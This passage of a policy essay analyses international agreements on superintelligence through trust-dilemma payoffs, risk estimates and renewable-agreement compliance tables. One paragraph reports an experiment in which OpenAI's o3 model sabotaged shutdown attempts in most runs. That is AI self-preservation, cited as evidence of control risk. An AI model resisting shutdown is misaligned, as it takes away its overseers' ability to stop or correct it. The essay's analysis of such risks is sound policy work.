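If both assumptions are true, a rival will see the project as a threat to its survival and may attack before it is finished. The leader is safe from attack only if it can hide the project, which would be very difficult at that scale, or if the race is so close that the rival still hopes to win. A close race leaves no time for safety. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast to provide a decisive advantage, and that speed would make it harder to control. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over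 their own country, and could use it to end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is at least as good when

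**10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q)**

This is true whenever q is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. Verification could therefore be far from perfect.

The result depends on racing alone being worth so little. If it were worth 9, q would have to be at least 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race regardless of what it expected the other to do. In Gan's model of a US–China pause, a successful breakout is likewise worth more than a joint pause. A state that grows more confident that it can control superintelligence and survive an attack could move from the first game to the prisoner's dilemma.

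Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a government might make this choice. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks that if it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead. If going ahead carried a separate 15 percent risk of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of disaster would be 23.5 percent and it should wait. Even without the risk of war, it should wait if verification cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent.

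The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on some points. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. They want to control only superintelligence projects, which they expect to need enormous, visible data centres. They acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make these projects harder to detect.

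Dodge and Hochberg also cite evidence that supports their opponents' concern about control. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they had. The tests were artificial and the model is now old, but the results give a government a reason not to develop AI as quickly as possible.

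Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Miles Brundage, makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies that competition is already causing companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being open, which a race for military advantage discourages.

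### Short agreements with an option to renew

A short agreement only has to satisfy its members until it expires. In the two-developer example, a permanent agreement with a fixed split fails the dynamic participation constraint on the day of signing, but a three-year one passes easily, and the parties can adjust the split when they renew. Likewise, in Gan's main example, a one-year pause between two countries would end well before the date when neither would pay for the necessary monitoring.

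Each party also risks less if it has misjudged the other's growth, because it can correct a bad rule at the next renewal without breaking the agreement. The US–China dialogue already works somewhat like this. Its first round ended with a plan to hold another before the end of the year, and either country could let the dialogue lapse without having given up much.

Even a short agreement needs payments that rise with the growing party's outside option, as in the three-year wage contract. If A and B renewed for three years in year 6, a flat payment of 11.73 a year would match what B could earn alone over the term, but B would leave after the first year. Payments of 10.63, 11.69 and 12.86 would keep B in the agreement.

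Compliance is harder to secure when a party doubts that the agreement will be renewed, because it has less to lose by cheating. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 a year to each party, cheating brings a one-time gain of 5, and a party caught cheating loses all later benefits. Without discounting, a constant 70 percent chance of renewal each year is enough to deter cheating. The table compares this with a chance that starts at 90 percent and falls by 10 percentage points a year as one party outgrows the agreement.

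| Year | Later benefits if the chance of renewal stays at 70% | Falling chance of renewal | Later benefits if the chance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 90% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 80% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 70% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 60% | 3.2 |

In year 3 the chance of renewal is the same in both cases, but when that chance is falling, the expected later benefits are only 4.3, so a party gains more by cheating. If both parties foresee this, cooperation fails from year 1, as it can under a known end date. An uncertain end gives little protection if everyone can see that renewal is becoming less likely. Real governments may cooperate for longer than this logic predicts, and deposits could replace some of the missing future benefits.

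Early renewal might also help. If the parties renewed a three-year agreement every year, each would always have at least two more years of benefits ahead, worth 6, which is more than the gain from cheating. A party that refused to renew would give the others two years' warning. But it would have only 3 left to lose in the first of those years and nothing in the second, so inspectors would have to be most vigilant after a refusal. If the others could predict the refusal years ahead, the temptation to cheat would arise in earlier years too, and a party's steady growth makes a refusal easier to predict.
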